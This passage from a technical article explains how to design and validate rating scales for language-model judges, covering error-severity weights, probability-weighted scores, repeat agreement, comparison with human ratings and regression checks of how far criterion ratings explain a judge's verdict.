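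Averaging the severities instead of adding them creates a different problem, because finding another error can make a text seem better. A text with one error of severity 4 has an average severity of 4. If the judge finds a second error of severity 2, the average falls to 3.

The annual translation competition of the Workshop on Machine Translation uses a simpler version of the weights, which Kim also describes. It has no critical level, most punctuation errors add only 0.1 to the penalty, and the total penalty for a sentence cannot exceed 25. A sentence with five major errors therefore gets the same penalty as one with ten. The cap keeps one very bad sentence from dominating an average, but it also gives the worst sentences the same score.

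### Calculating the overall score from the errors

Once every error has a weight, the overall score can be calculated, so the prompt no longer needs to ask for one. In the library summary, the wrong reopening date is a major error and the window repairs are at most a minor one, so the penalty is 5 + 1 = 6. On the competition's range from 0 to 25, a penalty of 6 converts to a score of 100 × (1 − 6/25) = 76 out of 100.

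If the judge only labels errors and a program calculates the score, the prompt needs one scale instead of two, so the judge can no longer confuse severity with overall quality. The score is also easy to explain and correct. The documentation for translate5, a program for managing translations, describes one mode in which the AI sets the score itself and another in which it only marks errors, and the program calculates the score from weights chosen by the project manager. In the second mode, if a reviewer deletes an error that the AI marked by mistake, the program recalculates the score. The project manager can also make terminology errors lower the score more than style errors do.

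A score calculated from errors leaves out everything else about the text. A gripping story and a dull one would both get full marks if neither contained mistakes. This matters little for the faithfulness of a summary, which mostly depends on avoiding errors, but a great deal for how engaging a chatbot's reply is. The weights also don't account well for errors that are worse together than apart, such as two small ambiguities that combine to make an instruction impossible to follow.

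Mistakes in finding errors also affect the score. Kim used an established MQM prompt to ask GPT-4o to classify the error in a marked passage of each translation. In one set of 1,000 translations, about half had no errors. The judge recognised none of these as correct and usually called the marked passage a major error, which would take 5 points off the score. The test was somewhat unfair, since marking a passage suggests that it contains an error and the prompt did not offer "no error" as a severity. But even with the best of Kim's revised prompts, the judge recognised only 16% of the correct translations.

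Calculated scores can also differ from people's overall impressions when experts mark the errors. Kim compared several scores for professional human translations from Chinese to English with people's overall ratings of them. The Pearson correlation with those ratings was 0.16 for scores calculated from experts' error marks and 0.10 for scores from the established prompt. The highest correlation, 0.35, came from a prompt that rated each error out of 100 instead of calling it minor or major. Error penalties and overall impressions evidently measure different things, although the correlations would probably be higher for texts of mixed quality. Nearly all these translations were good, which left little variation to correlate.

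The two scores also differ for the library summary, where the calculated score is 76 and a judge's Fair becomes 50. Neither is wrong, but a team should not mix the two in one comparison. A calculated score suits a team that has to justify each deduction or has a clear idea of how many points each error should lose. An overall rating from the judge is better for qualities that depend on merits as well as faults.

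### Reading the probabilities behind a label

A judge's single answer hides how close the decision was. The software normally keeps only the likeliest label, called the mode, and ignores the probabilities of the others. The alternative is to calculate the mean,

mean = Σ k × p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of the label with value k. In the earlier example of a judge choosing between Poor, Fair and Good, the probabilities were 24%, 67% and 9%, so the mean is 2 × 0.24 + 3 × 0.67 + 4 × 0.09 = 2.85. If another summary had the figures for Poor and Good the other way round, its mean would be 3.15. Both summaries would be labelled Fair, but the means show which one the judge leans towards.

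*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the two methods with four judges on pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Some comparisons used prompts that showed the judge one response at a time, and others used prompts that showed both. The table gives the RewardBench results for prompts that showed one response at a time, with ratings from 1 to 9. A judge got full credit for rating the better response higher and half credit for a tie.

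| Judge | With reasoning: mode | With reasoning: mean | Without reasoning: mode | Without reasoning: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o judged without reasoning, its most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean chose the better response 72% of the time. Since a tie already earns half credit, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points of the 4-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. Lengthening the scale from 9 points to 99 made GPT-4o's most likely ratings tie slightly more often, on 20% of the pairs, so a longer scale was no substitute for taking the mean.

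The gain should therefore be smaller for a team that already averages five judges, because that average breaks many ties by itself.

Asking the judge to explain its rating before giving it made the mean less useful. Removing the written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the mean was used as the score, but only 1.4 points when the mode was used. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge settling on one line of argument, which puts most of the probability on a single rating. On a range from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it.

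It can still make sense to have judges explain their ratings. For GPT-4o, the difference in the mean's accuracy was only 0.6 points, and an editor may need the explanation. Reasoning usually helped the small judges when they directly chose the better of two responses. Wang and colleagues also tried only one reasoning prompt for each kind of task. But a judge that lists errors before its overall label, as in OpeNLGauge, has already written much of its reasoning, so the probabilities of that label may add little.

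Wang and colleagues tested numbers and symbols as preference labels, but not adjectives. The method should also work with words. Zhuang and colleagues used labels such as "Somewhat Relevant" to rank documents, and their rankings were also much better with probabilities than with the written label alone. The method takes more care when a label has several tokens.

Suppose "Un" has a probability of 5% and "acceptable" follows it 80% of the time. Unacceptable then gets 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. Poor gets 20%, Fair 50%, Good 6% and Excellent almost nothing. These add up to 80%, and the other 20% is for replies that start differently. Dividing each figure by 0.8 gives 5%, 25%, 62.5% and 7.5%, and with the labels scored from 1 to 5, the mean is about 2.7. The software should also add together the probabilities of variants of the same label, such as "Good" and "good".

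Reading only the first token works tolerably for these five words, which all start with different letters, but it would fail to distinguish "Very good" from "Very poor". The mean also depends on the values assigned to the words, so it again matters whether the steps between them are equal.

Some commercial services don't provide a model's probabilities. In that case, a team can run the prompt several times with some randomness and average the ratings, as Stureborg and colleagues did. Several runs cost more than one, but each can follow a different line of reasoning, whereas the probabilities after one explanation reflect only that explanation.

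Label probabilities can support a decision with a threshold even if the labels have no numerical values. In the last example, the most likely label is Fair, but the probability of Poor or worse is 5% + 25% = 30%. The library could send an editor every summary for which this probability is above, say, 20%. When the judge gives a probability of 30%, people might not rate 30% of such summaries Poor or worse, so the library would have to set the threshold using summaries that people have already rated.

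## Checking a scale before relying on it

A team can test a scale on a couple of hundred of its own texts before using it on thousands. The test needs a few extra runs of the judge and some human ratings. If the prompt asks for severities as well as an overall score, it also needs a small set of texts with planted errors. The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless a sentence names the experiment they come from.

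### Run the prompt twice, then change one thing

The team should first run the same prompt twice on the same texts, with the settings the finished system will use. If the judge rates 200 summaries and gives 172 of them the same rating both times, repeat agreement is 172/200 = 0.86. A high figure shows only "consistency, not correctness", as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, puts it.

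Next, the team changes one property of the scale. It might replace the digits with words, for example, and keep the descriptions and everything else. Suppose 150 of the 200 ratings survive the change, which is 0.75. The excess disagreement is

0.86 − 0.75 = 0.11.

Kim and colleagues used this calculation for reversed scales. It allows for the roughly 28 ratings that would probably have changed anyway.

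An estimate from 200 texts is rough. Suppose 32 of them kept their rating only in the rerun and 10 kept it only after the labels changed. The 95% confidence interval for the excess then runs from about 0.05 to 0.17, so the labels very likely matter, but how much is unclear. If ratings changed at similar rates, a team would need about 2,000 texts to detect an excess of 0.02.

Kim and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap. They drew a new sample of the same size from the original texts, allowing repeats, recalculated the excess, and repeated this 2,000 times. Each interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. When several summaries came from one article, they drew whole articles rather than individual summaries, because ratings of related summaries are not independent.

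Running the changed prompt twice as well shows whether it is less repeatable than the original. If 164 of its ratings repeat (0.82), the average of the two repeat figures is 0.84 and the excess falls to 0.09. If the change alters the number of points on the scale, exact matches are no longer meaningful, and the team can compare rank correlations between runs instead.

Unreadable replies can distort all these figures. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, recorded "no preference" whenever their software could not extract a rating. For the judge DeepSeek-R1-32B, this happened in 8% to 40% of cases, depending on the setup. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened for 0.1% of correctness ratings but 33% of safety ratings. A default like this can make a judge look very consistent, because two failures on the same text count as a match. It is safer to keep only the texts that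 received a valid rating in every run and to report how many were removed. The remaining texts may be easier than average if the judge tends to fail on hard ones.

### Compare each scale with human ratings

Excess disagreement shows that the labels affect the ratings, but not which labels are better. To find out, the team compares both versions with the same human ratings. At least two people should rate each text, so that the team can compare how well the judge agrees with them to how well they agree with each other.

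*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, reports agreement both among people and between people and language-model judges. People scored answers from 0 to 3, and their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.80. Individual judges reached 0.79 to 0.83 with the same people, so they already agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A team that saw only the judges' figures might try to improve them by redesigning the scale.

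Kappa's correction for chance can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges, and their kappas on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench were 34 to 41 percentage points lower than their exact agreement. The correction is especially important when the two scales differ in length.

Suppose the judge's ratings have a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.61 on the verbal scale and 0.58 on the numerical scale. Both versions cover the same texts, so the team can bootstrap the difference between the correlations. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08, it includes zero, and the team can't tell which scale agrees better with human ratings.

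The texts used to check a scale should resemble the ones the judge will rate later. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges' ranks changed by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another. A scale can also suit one quality but not another, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff found with a scale from −3 to 3.

If human time is short, a second human opinion is most useful on texts where the judges disagree. In *CulturalRiddles*, people gave different scores to 39% of the answers on which two judges disagreed, about five times the rate for the other answers. But the team should measure agreement on a random sample, since a sample of hard cases would make every judge look worse than it is.

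### When more than one label is defensible

A judge and a person can choose different labels without disagreeing about the text. If a summary has one error that might mislead a few readers, both Fair and Good are defensible. In such cases, raters can be asked to pick one label (a forced choice) or every label that seems reasonable (a response set). *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares these two methods.

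Requiring people to choose a single label can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose people rate 100 summaries. Only one label is reasonable for 60 of them, while both Fair and Good are reasonable for the other 40. When people have to choose between Fair and Good, they choose Fair.

- Judge A accepts exactly the same labels as the people, but chooses Good when both fit. It matches their forced choices on 60 summaries.
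- Judge B chooses Fair when both fit, but gives an indefensible label to 20 of the 60 clear cases. It matches on 40 + 40 = 80.

Judge B has the higher agreement, although it is the only one that made real mistakes.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including the fluency of summaries and the toxicity of comments. They used various measures of agreement to choose a judge, then checked how well the chosen judge filtered out unwanted texts or estimated what share of texts had some property. Judges chosen by forced single ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets.

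That is the worst case, and on some tasks the usual measures selected the right judge. Summary fluency was one of the bad cases. A forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

The judges differed greatly in how they handled borderline texts. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For fluency, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53%.

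Guerdan and colleagues partly simulated the human ratings because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They tried a range of assumptions about which other labels people would have accepted. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until people were assumed to accept a second label about 20% to 30% of the time. The seriousness of the problem therefore depends on how often a team's own raters would do so, which the team can find out by asking them.

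Raters using a verbal scale may often find two words acceptable for the same item, because neighbouring words overlap in meaning. Raters can also hesitate between a 3 and a 4, and Guerdan and colleagues did not compare words with numbers. But if a prompt doesn't describe its levels, low agreement on Fair and Good may partly reflect raters' different habits in choosing between two acceptable words. These habits could also determine which scale appears better when a verbal scale is compared with a numerical one.

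The easiest remedy is to tell human raters and the judge what to do when two labels fit, for example to choose the lower one. This follows Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation, to specify the task fully. If no such rule makes sense, the raters and the judge can instead give response sets, which include every label they find acceptable. For each label, the team subtracts the share of the judge's runs that accept it from the share of raters who accept it, then squares the difference. The sum of these squares over all labels is zero when the raters and the judge agree perfectly.

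A team that already has many forced choices doesn't need to collect all its ratings again. In the experiment, 100 texts with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how forced choices relate to response sets, and choosing judges by the resulting measure worked almost as well as choosing them by complete response sets. The method works only for scales with separate labels, not for a continuous score from 0 to 100.

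### A check for scale confusion

A prompt that asks for both severities and an overall score needs another check. The one proposed here is motivated by the confusion that Kartáč and colleagues reported. It deliberately plants errors, as Hu and colleagues did to study confusion between aspects of quality. It is not an established test, so its accuracy is unknown.

Suppose a person writes three summaries of each of 40 notices and plants one error in each summary. For each notice, one error is trivial, one is disastrous, and one is serious but leaves the summary partly useful. The table shows the three errors for the library notice, with severity rated from 1 to 5 and the overall score given in words.

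| Planted error | Correct ratings | Severity read backwards | Overall scale read backwards | Severity copied into overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows instead of roof | 2, Good | 4 | Poor | Poor |
| Library stays open during the repairs | 5, Unacceptable | 1 | Excellent | Excellent |
| Reopens on Wednesday instead of Thursday | 4, Fair | 2 | Fair | Good |

The trivial and disastrous errors make confusion easy to see, because hardly anyone would defend a severity of 1 for telling readers that a closed library is open. But only the wrong date shows whether the judge copied a severity or reversed the overall scale.

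The team then counts three things:

- **Labels from the wrong scale**, such as a severity of "Poor". The count should use the raw replies, before any software repairs them or asks again. In OpeNLGauge, for example, the model that merges the error lists also tidies them, which could hide such mistakes.
- **Severities that run backwards.** For each notice, the team checks whether the trivial error has a higher severity than the disastrous one.
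- **Overall scores that merely repeat a severity.** With Unacceptable as 1 and Excellent as 5, none of the correct pairs in the table has the same number twice, so any match deserves a look.

A person should read the explanations in the suspicious replies. If a judge gives the window repairs a 4 and explains that readers need to know which part of the building is unsafe, it has misjudged the error. If it calls the error harmless but still gives a 4, it has probably misread the scale.

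To test whether combining the scales causes the reversals, the team can also ask for severities alone in a separate prompt. Suppose severities run backwards for 6 of the 40 notices in the combined prompt and for 1 in the separate prompt. That suggests the combination is the cause, and separate calls may help. If the count is 6 in both prompts, the judge reverses the severity scale even when it appears alone, and describing the two ends of the scale more clearly is more likely to help.

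A check that finds no confusion between the scales may still have missed a low rate of it. If mistakes occur independently at a fixed rate and none appears in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is about 3/n. The limit is roughly 7% for 40 notices, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases.

Software can keep checking replies for contradictions after the test. For example, a rating of "Fair" with an empty error list breaks OpeNLGauge's rules, and a rating of "Excellent" next to an error of severity 5 is just as suspicious. These checks need no human ratings, but they miss replies in which the ratings on both scales are wrong but consistent with each other.

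### Compare severities with human severities

Even when a judge keeps its two scales separate, its severity ratings can differ from people's, so they need to be checked against human ratings of severity.

Ordinary texts are hard to use for checking a severity scale because people often mark different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked errors in the same texts. The F1 between the groups was 0.34 when the marked passages only had to overlap, and 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. GPT-4o reached 0.19 and 0.09 against one of the groups. Two raters' severity ratings can be compared only on errors that both raters marked, and in such data these may be few and unusual. If errors are planted in the texts, everyone can rate the same ones.

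Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, used planted errors in short Chinese descriptions of pictures. Changing one character made a person's age, sex, clothing colour or type of clothing wrong. In one condition, 25 students and several models saw the correct description next to the wrong one and rated the quality of the wrong one from 0 to 100, where a lower rating meant a more serious error. The table shows how many points lower each of the other errors scored than a wrong age.

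| Rater | Wrong sex | Wrong colour | Wrong type of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25.3 | 12.5 | −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 | −1.3 | −9.0 |
| Doubao | 22.1 | 4.2 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | −1.0 | −8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.3 | −4.4 | −10.8 |

Like people, all the models treated a wrong sex as worse than a wrong age. People also treated a wrong colour as clearly worse than a wrong age, but none of the models made a statistically significant distinction between the two. The experiment used only eight pictures, and the models are now old, so current judges may do better.

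An average over all errors would have hidden the problem with colours. A team should therefore plant several examples of each kind of error that matters to it, such as wrong dates, names and prices, and compare the severities kind by kind.

The human ratings should come from people who resemble the eventual readers. The students considered a wrong sex the worst error, but participants in the earlier experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted had ranked a wrong colour as the worst.

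### How far a judge's ratings explain its verdict

Many prompts ask for ratings on several criteria and then for an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues measured how much of the verdict those ratings explain, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives its verdict. The five ratings and the verdict each have five levels, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, which become the numbers 1 to 5.

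The method is a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall verdict o from the five ratings c₁ to c₅:

o = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₅c₅ + error.

The share of the variation that the ratings explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²,

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the ratings determine the verdict completely, and 0 means that they are no help in predicting it. Feuer and colleagues also tried a formula with squares and products of the ratings, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. This raised R² by less than 0.04. The table gives the higher figures.

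| Judge | Share of the verdict explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between ratings was also above 0.93, so the five ratings provided little more information than one.

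*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained part as implicit bias, meaning the influence of things outside the rubric. A low R² does not prove such influence, because the regression uses the same weights for all requests, while the Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to consider how to weight the criteria for each one. Suppose a judge bases its verdicts on correctness alone for half the requests and on style alone for the other half. If the two ratings vary equally and are uncorrelated, R² is only 0.5, although every verdict follows directly from the rubric.

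This objection is weaker when the criteria are correlated. With a correlation of 0.93 between correctness and style, the same judge would have an R² of about 0.97. So if the high correlations hold for individual answers and not only for averages, changing weights can't account for most of the unexplained variation.

Random variation in the verdict also lowers R². Unreadable ratings can lower it too, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a third of the safety ratings were ties that the software had filled in.

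R² doesn't measure whether the verdict is right. A judge with a low R² might have formed a sound overall impression and rated the separate criteria badly, while a judge that picked a winner at random and then favoured it on every criterion would have an R² of 1.

A low R² does show that the ratings explain the verdict poorly. To judge how low is too low, a team can run the same regression on human ratings of the same texts. The regression should use individual verdicts, because averaging can hide the problem. When Feuer and colleagues applied the method to the benchmark's final rankings, which use a system like chess ratings, R² was almost exactly 1.

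The same regression can test a prompt that asks for severities, with the highest severity and the total penalty as the predictors.
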